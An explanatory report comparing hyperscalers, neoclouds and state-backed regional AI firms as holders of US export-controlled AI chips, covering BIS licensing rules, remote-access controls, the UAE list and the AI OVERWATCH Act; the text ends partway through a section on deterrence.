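# Judging cloud providers as trusted holders of export-controlled AI chips: hyperscalers and regional AI firms compared

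## Compute intermediaries and the export rules that reach them

A compute intermediary is a company that holds AI chips and sells or lends their computing power to others. The best-known examples are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Others include newer companies that do little except rent out chips, and firms that build data centres for their home region with state funding. Many organisations that train or run large AI models own none of the hardware they use. Renting usually makes sense because a large cluster of chips is expensive to buy, needs a lot of power and cooling, and costs less per chip to run as it grows.

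Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The restrictions apply chiefly to Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

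Export controls are simplest to apply to a physical shipment with a known destination. Once chips are running in a data centre abroad, customers anywhere can use them over a network, and the company that runs the data centre chooses those customers.

### One server, from the designer to the final user

The Nvidia H100 dates from 2022 and is still a common yardstick for AI chips. Nvidia designs it in California, and a foundry in Taiwan fabricates it. The EAR still apply because they cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro might then mount eight H100s in a server with processors, memory and networking, and sell the server. Up to this point, every firm in the chain sells goods and knows at least its own buyer.

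Suppose the buyer is a data-centre company in Malaysia. It might run the server itself or lease it to a cloud operator, which sells time on it. The operator sells some of that time directly and some in bulk to a reseller, and one of the reseller's customers is a start-up training a language model. The start-up, as the final user, may never have dealt with anyone above the reseller and may not know which country the server is in.

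The exporter chose only the Malaysian company. The Malaysian company chose the operator, the operator chose the reseller, and the reseller chose the start-up. Any company that physically held the machine could also have sold it or shipped it onward. An exporter who asks about these later choices may get no answer. *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), a Census Bureau guide for people who file export records, includes a scenario in which a foreign distributor refuses, for competitive reasons, to name its customers to the American seller. The bureau counts the request itself as due diligence but warns that the seller may not get the information.

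### The terms of the regulations

The EAR distinguish exports, reexports, and in-country transfers of controlled items. Under BIS's section *Export*, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. Transit stops do not change the destination, so a server shipped from the United States through Singapore to Malaysia is an export to Malaysia. A reexport, as BIS explains it, is a shipment from one foreign country to another. Under BIS's section *Transfer (in-country)*, an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country, even if the item does not move. For example, an operator in Malaysia makes a transfer by handing a server over to a military laboratory without unplugging it.

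Any of the three may need a licence. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* defines a licence as an authority that BIS issues for a particular export or other regulated activity. A licence exception is a standing permission to proceed without a licence under stated conditions. Officials review a licence application before anything ships, whereas an exporter relying on an exception generally judges for itself whether it meets the conditions.

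Whether a licence is needed depends on what BIS calls the facts of the transaction, starting with what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it. The Entity List, explained in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), names foreign organisations and people that cannot receive specified items without a licence. For advanced chips, the recipient's ownership also matters. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company needs a licence if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain), are in a D:5 country or Macau. This applies wherever the company itself is located, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm needs a licence.

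Two categories on a licence application, ultimate consignee and end user, cause problems when the recipient is a cloud company. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses them. BIS excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries from both roles, but by "intermediary" it means someone who handles goods on another's behalf, such as a freight forwarder or a bank. A cloud provider takes delivery for its own business, so it fits the definition of ultimate consignee and usually that of end user too. The customer who trains a model on the chips receives no goods and has no obvious place on the form.

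The remaining term is "knowledge", which many of the EAR's duties depend on. It covers both certainty and awareness of a high probability, and BIS will infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. An exporter therefore cannot avoid these duties by deliberately not asking where the chips are going. BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that an item may be headed for an improper use, user or destination.

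### Measuring a chip

The rules need a measure of how powerful a chip is, and the EAR use total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to entry 3A090, the control list's entry for AI chips, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on.

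Nvidia's published peak for the server-board version of the H100 is about 989.4 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the TPP formula excludes that speedup. Nvidia counts multiplications and additions separately, while MacTOPS counts each pair as one operation, so the MacTOPS value is half the published peak, or about 494.7. The TPP is then 2 × 494.7 × 16, or roughly 15,830. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same TPP because the chip handles them twice as fast.

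In October 2023, BIS rewrote entry 3A090 in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and set its main threshold at 4,800 TPP, which the H100 exceeds more than three times over. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, so an eight-chip H100 server has about 127,000. The newest restrictions on data centres begin at 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. This is close to the TechCrunch estimate of about 750 relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

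### Diversion and remote access

Two things can go wrong after the server reaches Malaysia. Someone can transfer it, or some of its chips, to a place or person that the rules do not allow, which is called diversion. Or a restricted customer can use the server over the network while it stays in place, which is called remote access. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as typically renting capacity in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology.

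For most of the history of cloud computing, the EAR controlled shipments of hardware but largely left remote use of it alone. In an advisory opinion on grid and cloud services, BIS (2009) reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service falls outside the EAR. The provider therefore had no duty to ask a customer's nationality. However, sending the customer controlled software could still count as an export, and an American provider could not knowingly assist certain missile or chemical and biological weapons work.

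This mattered little until chips became scarce in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), by the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, though the article points out that companies had less reason to smuggle when renting seemed legal.

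BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, changed this. (It uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules use "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.) An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Access through a middleman counts, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, so the reseller in the Malaysian example does not exempt the operator. If a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, that is a red flag the exporter has to resolve before it ships. If a data centre takes on customers covered by the rule after the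 export, its owner or operator must get the licence. This applies even if the owner or operator had no part in the original export, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS maintains that its 2023 controls already covered this kind of rental, a position that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The dispute affects any review of a provider's record, because BIS may now hold a 2024 contract against the provider even if both parties thought it was lawful at the time.

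A provider can handle one of the two risks well and the other badly. On ChinaTalk's *Emergency Edition*, a podcast recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other clouds. This is one analyst's remark, and the companies could reasonably have thought the business legal. The chips ByteDance used could all have been accounted for in well-guarded buildings. Conversely, a small operator could turn away every Chinese customer and then lose a rack of servers from a badly guarded warehouse. Counting chips would expose that loss, but an assessor would need customer records to identify a provider that serves Chinese companies.

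### Kinds of provider

Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies with data centres around the world. Lists of them often include Alibaba and Tencent, but in arguments about export control the word mostly means Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Besides raw computing, they sell storage, identity systems, databases and hundreds of other services. Ryo Koyama, an industry veteran whom ITPro interviewed for *Dawn of the neoclouds*, estimates that reproducing all this takes a decade and an enormous amount of capital.

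Neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips. Many began as bitcoin miners, which already had power connections and knew how to cool dense racks of machines, and others are new venture-backed companies. Some rent out bare machines with little software on top, so they tend to know less about what their customers are doing. Dave McCarthy of the research firm IDC calls this bare-metal business "incredibly fragile", and Koyama observes that much of the borrowing behind neoclouds assumes a resale price for used chips that no market has yet tested. Lenders have the most obvious reason to worry, but this is also an export-control problem because a neocloud short of cash has a motive to accept doubtful customers, and one that fails leaves controlled chips for its creditors to sell.

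Under the current rules, whether a neocloud is American can matter more than its size. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A young American neocloud can therefore qualify for the exemption on the same terms as Microsoft, while a larger and older Malaysian competitor cannot.

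State-backed regional AI firms, such as G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, serve a national plan as well as customers. Most of the good figures on their scale describe intentions. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, lists what the two governments and Washington announced in May 2025: a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year for the United Arab Emirates, and more than $80 billion of cross-border AI investment involving Saudi Arabia. Patel put both Meta's entire capacity at the start of 2024 and the capacity Malaysia had been adding over a few years at around three gigawatts, so the Abu Dhabi campus alone would be larger than either. Chips bound for the Emirates now need a licence too, except in dealings among preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls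 In The Cloud* (2026).

The categories overlap. A regional firm can own a campus where a hyperscaler operates the machines, and a hyperscaler can rent capacity from a neocloud to cover a shortage. An assessor therefore has to ask who owns the chips, who runs them and who signs up the customers, because these may be three different companies.

### Providers as part of the regulatory machinery

Before export law took up the idea, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments regulate advanced AI partly through the companies that supply its computing power. There are good precedents in airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some, and in banks, which keep records, verify customers and block illicit transfers. According to the paper, compute providers are even better placed for this role, because far fewer companies can host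 the largest AI systems than can run a bank.

Heim and colleagues gave cloud providers four roles. As securers, they protect customers' models and data from theft and attack. As record keepers, they hold information on who used how much computing power, which investigators can consult after an incident. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and activities. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. Much of this needed no new technology in 2024. Providers already had billing records and basic data on how their hardware was running, which would probably be enough to distinguish training a large model from running it and to add up the computing involved. They could not check finer details, such as what data went into a model, without seeing the customer's code and data.

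The paper took as its model the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, under which cloud companies were to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The paper was mainly about the safety of the most capable AI systems, with export control in the background, and it presented oversight by providers as a more precise alternative to broad controls on chips. Since then, export rules have come closer to merging the two by making verification and enforcement a condition of getting the chips. A rule on chip exports to China in the Federal Register (2026) requires the ultimate consignee to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the November rule relies on data centres to know who owns their customers.

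The analogy with banks is weakest when the provider is abroad. A bank checks its customers under a charter, and its supervisor can inspect its books and close it down. BIS has no such authority over a data-centre operator in Johor or Riyadh. It can penalise violations after the fact and refuse the next shipment. Refusing a shipment is a serious threat to a company that must keep buying new chips, but much less of one to a company that already has all it wants.

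## How the rules have sorted providers since 2024

BIS has less control over a foreign data centre after delivery, so since 2024 it has tried several ways of deciding in advance which recipients to trust without a licence for each sale. Two of those arrangements have ended. They still matter because a bill close to passage in Congress would bring back some of their tests, and because BIS designed them to examine individual companies far more closely than it does under the exemptions now in force.

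### Preapproved data centres, October 2024

By 2024 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Each licence covers a particular export, so the system suits a single machine better than a data centre that receives thousands of servers over several years. BIS already avoided this problem for other goods through its validated end user programme, under which officials vetted a recipient once and exporters could then ship to it without a separate application each time.

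The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, issued in October 2024, opened the programme to data centres. Officials considered data centres vital to AI development worldwide, which the United States wanted to support at little risk to its own security. Operators could apply from any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except those in Country Group D:5. BIS kept most of the existing framework and added conditions for data centres, including strict security standards.

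The change did not specify who should apply when one company owns the chips and another runs them. In January 2025, BIS said that the owner should apply and that a separate operator also needed validated status. An owner that could not vouch for everything itself had to name the other companies involved, and BIS could ask those companies for written assurances. In the Malaysian example, the data-centre company that bought the server and the cloud operator that leased it would both have needed approval.

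### The AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world but relaxed it for some countries.

Eighteen allies got nearly unrestricted access to the chips: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. BIS chose places whose governments had acted to prevent diversion and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company could receive chips in these countries after signing a certificate, provided that it and any parent company were based in the group. The certificate included a promise not to rent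 companies from outside the group enough computing power to train the most advanced models. China and the rest of D:5 stayed closed, as did Macau.

Every other country fell in between, including Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states. A company there could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, which all such buyers in the country shared. BIS could double the allocation if the country's government gave satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. To build on a larger scale, a company needed validated status, which BIS now split into two types.

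Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of the eighteen allies. A single approval let the holder build data centres anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, although it had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre. National status was open to companies from any country outside D:5 and Macau, and came with a fixed chip allowance for each country where the holder operated. The holder's government also had to have an arrangement with Washington.

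Hyperscalers and regional firms faced much the same vetting under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (VEU stands for validated end user). An applicant needed either a record of good security and compliance with American export law or a credible plan to achieve them. The second option mattered to new regional firms, which had no long record. The applicant, its parents and its subsidiaries also had to be free of ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence bodies covered by American export rules. The applicant also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in D:5 countries.

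After approval, a holder had to give BIS a building-by-building inventory of its advanced chips every February and August. It had to keep records for five years, cooperate with audits and report any condition it failed to meet. BIS could withdraw the status in one country or everywhere. No exemption now in force imposes comparable duties on the company that receives the chips.

So a firm from Abu Dhabi and a firm from Seattle would have answered nearly the same questions about their conduct, but the location of their headquarters determined how much each could build and where.

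### A worked example of the caps

BIS let each Universal holder install at most 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the eighteen allies, and at most 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. A holder with American headquarters also had to keep at least half of the total in the United States. The total was the aggregate TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

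Take an American cloud company that owns the equivalent of one million H100s, or about 15.8 billion TPP. The caps would have worked out as follows:

- At most 500,000 H100s could be outside the United States.
- Of those, at most 250,000 could be outside the allied countries.
- At most 70,000 could be in any one country outside the allied group, such as the United Arab Emirates.

To use its full allowance of 250,000 chips, the company would have had to spread them over at least four countries, because three countries at 7 per cent each come to only 21 per cent. Adding chips at home would have raised every limit. New chips abroad also counted towards the total, so a company with 930,000 H100s, all in the United States, could have added 70,000 in Abu Dhabi and reached exactly 7 per cent.

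National holders had fixed amounts instead. In each country, one company could have the following installed base:

| Period | Allowance per company, per country (TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266 million | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

By the third quarter of 2025, an approved Emirati company could have installed more chips in the Emirates than the American company with a million H100s. To match the Emirati company's 2027 allowance while keeping under 7 per cent of its chips there, the American company would have needed about 4.6 million H100s in all. Universal status was more flexible than National status, but it could allow fewer chips in a single Gulf country. BIS had set the National amounts about a year behind the cluster size it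 thought developers would need to train the most advanced models, so that regional firms could build large data centres without reaching the frontier.

These limits would have conflicted with the Gulf deals of May 2025. The plan to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year would have put a single National holder over its 2027 allowance in the first year, even if every chip had been an H100 rather than a newer model.

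### Eighteen months without a company test

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, so the caps never bound anyone. But the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, which still contained the validated end user guidelines in August 2026. Morrison Foerster describes a long period of uncertainty over which parts of the rule still applied, especially where the rule had written earlier BIS guidance into law.

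In practice BIS went back to sorting mainly by destination. It enforced the licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in groups of close partners, and for companies anywhere with parents in Macau or a D:5 country. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were outside those groups, so a locally owned provider there could receive tens of thousands of chips without BIS vetting it, though the exporter still had to watch for red flags and prohibited uses.

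The rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS's interim rule on remote access took effect. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also removed the data-centre validated end user programme, including the original October 2024 status and its Universal and National versions, so no provider can now hold that status for AI chips. BIS kept an exception for companies that manufacture or store advanced chips, and its controls still apply worldwide to chips made abroad with American technology.

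### The United Arab Emirates list, July 2026

The only surviving scheme that approves data-centre companies by name applies only to the United Arab Emirates. BIS set it up in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a final rule published in the Federal Register and in force since 10 July 2026. The rule also moved the Emirates into A:5, a group of close partners, from D:3 and D:4, the groups for countries of concern over chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4).

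Adding the Emirates to Country Group A:5 would ordinarily have let exporters ship advanced chips across the country without a licence, because BIS does not enforce the chip licence requirement for A:5 destinations. BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates anyway and exempted only the recipients named in Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. The exemption applies only when the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list, so an exporter cannot use it to supply an unlisted Emirati operator through a listed one.

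The supplement contains three groups, on different terms.

Government agencies of the Emirates, including the defence ministry and armed forces, can receive advanced chips and many other controlled goods. This approval does not cover state-owned corporations, government contractors or grantees. The exclusion is an important limit for regional AI firms because many of them have state funding.

Eight American companies have the same broad access: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Their approval also covers their subsidiaries and has no expiry date. For goods other than chips, they can also use License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization), which allows shipments of many controlled goods to trusted partners without individual licences. BIS gives the example of thermal imaging cameras, which a new data centre might need for security. The list matches the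 cloud business only loosely. Besides the four hyperscalers, it includes OpenAI, which mainly develops AI models, and Apple, which mainly makes consumer devices, but no American neocloud.

G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 make up the remaining group. They can receive chips without a licence but cannot use License Exception STA, and their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says in the preamble that if the two fail to "become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to reapply to keep their status, but it does not explain what this involves. Elsewhere in the chip rules, BIS looks at where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. That would suggest a move of headquarters or a new American parent, but nothing in the rule confirms this.

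G42's approval may not last beyond April, even if the company moves its headquarters to the United States. The condition about becoming American appears only in the preamble. Under the note in the regulation itself, the approval expires in all cases unless BIS gives notice, so G42 would be wise to get written confirmation even after such a move. A contract for chips that arrive in summer 2027 should not assume that the approval will still be in force.

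Other companies, American or Emirati, can apply to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, whether to approve the company for chips, for STA or for both. BIS notifies the applicant within five days of the decision and, if the company is approved, starts the process of adding it to the list. The rule gives the Defense and Energy departments no role in the decision, whereas under the Diffusion Rule they were to help review the allocations every year.

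BIS assesses STA requests case by case against American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". For chips it prescribes the same procedure but states no separate standard. It seems reasonable to expect the same two considerations to count, but applicants have no guidance as detailed as the nineteen paragraphs of 2025. BIS also published no assessment of the ten companies already on the list. Its stated reasons concern the country: military cooperation, investment in the United States, the Emirates' own export controls, and the presence there of an American export control officer. These are reasons to trust the Emirati government, but they give an assessor little basis for judging G42, whose earlier Chinese connections had worried American officials.

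Providers on the list are still subject to the EAR's restrictions on particular end uses and end users, so the November 2026 control on renting computing power to Chinese companies applies to both Microsoft and G42.

Companies off the list can still get chips. BIS reviews licence applications for the Emirates with a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and it has promised favourable treatment for applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. BIS expected the whole July rule, which covers many goods besides chips, to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. Being on the list mainly brings speed and certainty. An unlisted provider will probably get its chips, but officials will see its application first and can attach conditions.

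### The five-country licence, November 2026

BIS imposed the November 2026 licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it judged the risk of diversion there too high. The exemption for American companies requires no application and, unlike the Emirates list, does not name the companies it covers. The exporter must file monthly reports with BIS under a new section of the EAR, § 743.10, which places no reporting duty on the recipient.

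The nationality of a provider's ultimate parent is a very weak test of trustworthiness. It ignores the company's experience and any large foreign shareholder that isn't the ultimate parent. But it does give the United States legal reach, because officials can inspect an American parent's records, sue it and prosecute its managers at home.

The exemption's wording may be ambiguous when several companies share a site. Morrison Foerster and A&O Shearman both summarize it as covering American ultimate consignees "or" end users, whereas the Emirates exemption requires the consignee and all end users to be on the list. Read literally, the "or" wording could exempt a delivery to a Malaysian landlord for an American tenant. It would be safer for an exporter to get BIS's view before relying on that reading.

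According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, BIS reviews applications to supply any other provider in the five countries case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. A provider can do little about either. It is also in a worse position than an unlisted company in the Emirates, which starts with a presumption of approval.

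Singapore has already begun seeking relief from the restrictions. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, on 17 November, and the two agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted access. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check companies there. Wong also argued that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, and that the government tracks the ones that do. If the talks succeed, the result could be something like the Emirates list, which Singapore does not have at present.

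The requirement could still change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Shipments already on their way on 19 November fall under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as evidence that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

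### The same company in different countries

Under the two schemes, a provider's treatment depends heavily on where it wants to build. Microsoft needs no licence in the Emirates, because it is on the list, and none in Malaysia, provided the exporter reports. It does need one in Saudi Arabia, which is in group D:4, because the exemption for American companies covers only the five countries BIS added in November. The application would start with a presumption of approval.

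The rules treat regional firms just as unevenly. G42 can import chips into the Emirates without a licence until April 2027. Humain needs a licence in Saudi Arabia, although it too benefits from the presumption of approval. The Commerce Department had already authorised sales to both firms in November 2025. A Malaysian provider with better controls than either firm would get case-by-case review. An American neocloud opening its first site in Malaysia would need no licence, but it would need one in the Emirates, where it is not on the list.

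These outcomes reflect each government's relationship with Washington and the location of a company's headquarters, not an examination of how the companies look after their chips or choose their customers. Someone assessing a provider can use them to find out whether a licence is needed, but they are poor evidence of whether the provider is reliable.

### Bills that define a trusted American company

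Congress may soon add a fuller test through the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill is mainly meant to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China, but it would also create a "trusted United States person" status. A company with that status could send covered chips to most of the world without a licence, as long as it or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of them once they were running.

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) in December 2025. The committee approved an amended version the next month by 42 votes to 2, as reported in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), over the objections of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. A bipartisan group of senators led by Jim Banks followed in April with the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).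 Under the Senate text, Commerce would have to write standards that include:

- reasonable physical and digital security, including controls on remote access and on the repair and disposal of chips;
- a ban on installing most of the company's advanced computing power outside the United States;
- a limit of 10 per cent on total ultimate ownership by entities based in, or doing most of their business in, China and other countries of concern;
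- "robust know-your-customer standards";
- a preference for chips from factories that support American semiconductor manufacturing;
- yearly audits or attestations covering everything above except the factory preference.

The original House bill had no know-your-customer requirement, a serious omission when the company's main business is renting chips to others. The senators also narrowed the permitted destinations by ruling out Macau, Hong Kong and every D:5 country, whereas the House bill would have ruled out six named countries.

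Several of these standards resemble those for the abandoned Universal status. The requirement to keep most computing power at home is nearly the same as the 50 per cent cap, but the bill has no equivalent of the 7 per cent limit for a single country. A hyperscaler with two million H100s could put 500,000 in Abu Dhabi, as long as it kept most of its chips in the United States. The preference for certain factories is industrial policy unrelated to a company's reliability, so an assessor can set it aside.

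G42 would also struggle to meet the home-majority rule even if it became an American company. Its largest projects are in Abu Dhabi, so most of its computing power would probably be abroad. Its Emirati ownership would not breach the 10 per cent limit, which applies only to ownership from countries of concern.

The bill's effect on many American providers would depend on the country. In Malaysia they already have an exemption that requires no designation, and the April text would not repeal it. The new status would help more in Saudi Arabia, where every American provider now needs a licence, and in the Emirates for those not on the list. It would not exempt anyone from the November control on remote access, because the bill waives only §§ 742.6 and 744.23 of the EAR and that control is in § 744.24. The bill would also require officials to consider extending the scheme to companies from allied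 countries, but would not require them to extend it.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that negotiators made few changes. The act has a good chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but neither chamber has voted on the final package. The year before, Nvidia and the White House got a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's bill. Even if the current bill becomes law, Commerce would have to take public comment and write the standards before it could designate anyone.

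### The regimes compared

| Regime | Test used | Who passes | Duties | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre validated end user (October 2024) | BIS vets the company and its data centre | Approved operators in licence-requiring countries outside D:5 | Security and other conditions agreed with BIS | Ended 19 November 2026 |
| Universal status (AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025) | Headquarters in the US or one of 18 allies, plus vetting | Approved hyperscalers and other firms from those countries | Caps of 25% outside the allied group and 7% per country; US firms keep half at home; chip inventories twice a year | Never enforced; rescinded 19 November 2026 |
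| National status (AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025) | Headquarters outside D:5 and Macau, plus vetting and an agreement between governments | Approved firms, including regional ones | Fixed allowance per country; chip inventories twice a year | Never enforced; rescinded 19 November 2026 |
| UAE list: American companies | Named in Supplement No. 8 | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | End-use and end-user restrictions still apply | In force, no expiry date |
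| UAE list: Emirati companies | Named in Supplement No. 8 | G42 and Core42, for chips only | End-use and end-user restrictions still apply | In force; expires 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
| UAE list: government | Being an agency of the Emirati government | Ministries and armed forces, but not state-owned companies | End-use and end-user restrictions still apply | In force, no expiry date |
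| Five-country exemption (November 2026) | Headquarters or ultimate parent in the US | Any American company building in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Exporter reports monthly | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Trusted United States person (AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate text) | Security, location of chips, ownership and customer checks | American companies that Commerce designates | Yearly audit or attestation; company keeps ownership and control of the chips | Cleared for the defence bill; not yet law |

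## Why hyperscalers are trusted first, and how far the reasons hold

BIS's lists and exemptions sort providers mainly by nationality and diplomacy, but people who defend a preference for hyperscalers usually give reasons that concern the companies themselves. They argue that American courts and regulators can reach the parent company, which has far more to lose than a violation could earn. The company also already runs compliance, identity and audit systems, controls its own sites, and deals with the government repeatedly. These reasons are plausible, but their strength depends on how large penalties are in practice, what individual staff stand to gain, and how these companies have behaved before.

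### The case for the large clouds

The simplest reason is legal reach, which extends to what a company's subsidiaries do abroad. BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) announced a fine over sales by Microsoft's Russian subsidiary. In it, Matthew Axelrod, the head of export enforcement, said that American companies "will be held accountable for the activities of their foreign subsidiaries".

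In practice, a provider with good lawyers can slow down a legal demand for data. In 2016 the Justice Department served Google with a search warrant for information about BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange suspected of money laundering. Google relied on a precedent that such warrants covered only data stored in the United States, and it stored its data around the world. Congress had to clarify the law with the CLOUD Act in 2018. According to Forkast, Google eventually agreed with the department to hire an outside compliance professional and report every six months.

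A hyperscaler also has a lot to lose, because it sells to governments and banks and needs export approvals for each new region it enters. Dylan Patel predicted on ChinaTalk that companies with Universal status under the 2025 rule would "benefit massively", which implies that losing that status would hurt just as much.

On the same programme Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research group RAND, argued for the large clouds on the basis of their compliance systems. He said they have big legal teams and already hold certificates under FedRAMP, the American government's security programme for the cloud services it buys. He doubted that a small supplier in Nepal could get through the same process, and asked whether a company that couldn't should be building an AI data centre.

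Oracle has made the most confident argument that hyperscalers can be trusted because they control their sites. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, its executive vice president, Ken Glueck (2025), wrote that nobody could divert worrying quantities of chips from American cloud providers without getting caught. He reasoned that providers watch their chips closely because the chips earn money, and that most are "on rails", meaning that they are built and supported in ways that limit other uses. This is a reasonable argument about theft, but it doesn't address remote access, where the chips stay in place and the wrong customer pays to use them. Glueck also asked how the rule would treat data centres that other companies manage and cloud equipment inside a bank's own building, which shows that a hyperscaler does not always control the site.

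Finally, hyperscalers are trusted because of their long-standing relationships. Lennart Heim, who helped write the 2024 proposal to govern AI through cloud companies, argued on the podcast that governments should move from watching chips to watching who uses the computing power, through continuous dealings with a trusted operator. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) traces the general theory to Adam Smith, who observed that a trader who deals with his neighbours every day has too much to lose by cheating them, unlike one who deals with strangers.

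### A deterrence calculation

Much of this reduces to a standard calculation from the economics of crime. A firm that cares only about money complies when

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the authorities detect a violation and act on it, L is what the firm then loses, and G is what the violation earns. Legal reach and good records raise p. A large business that depends on government goodwill raises L.

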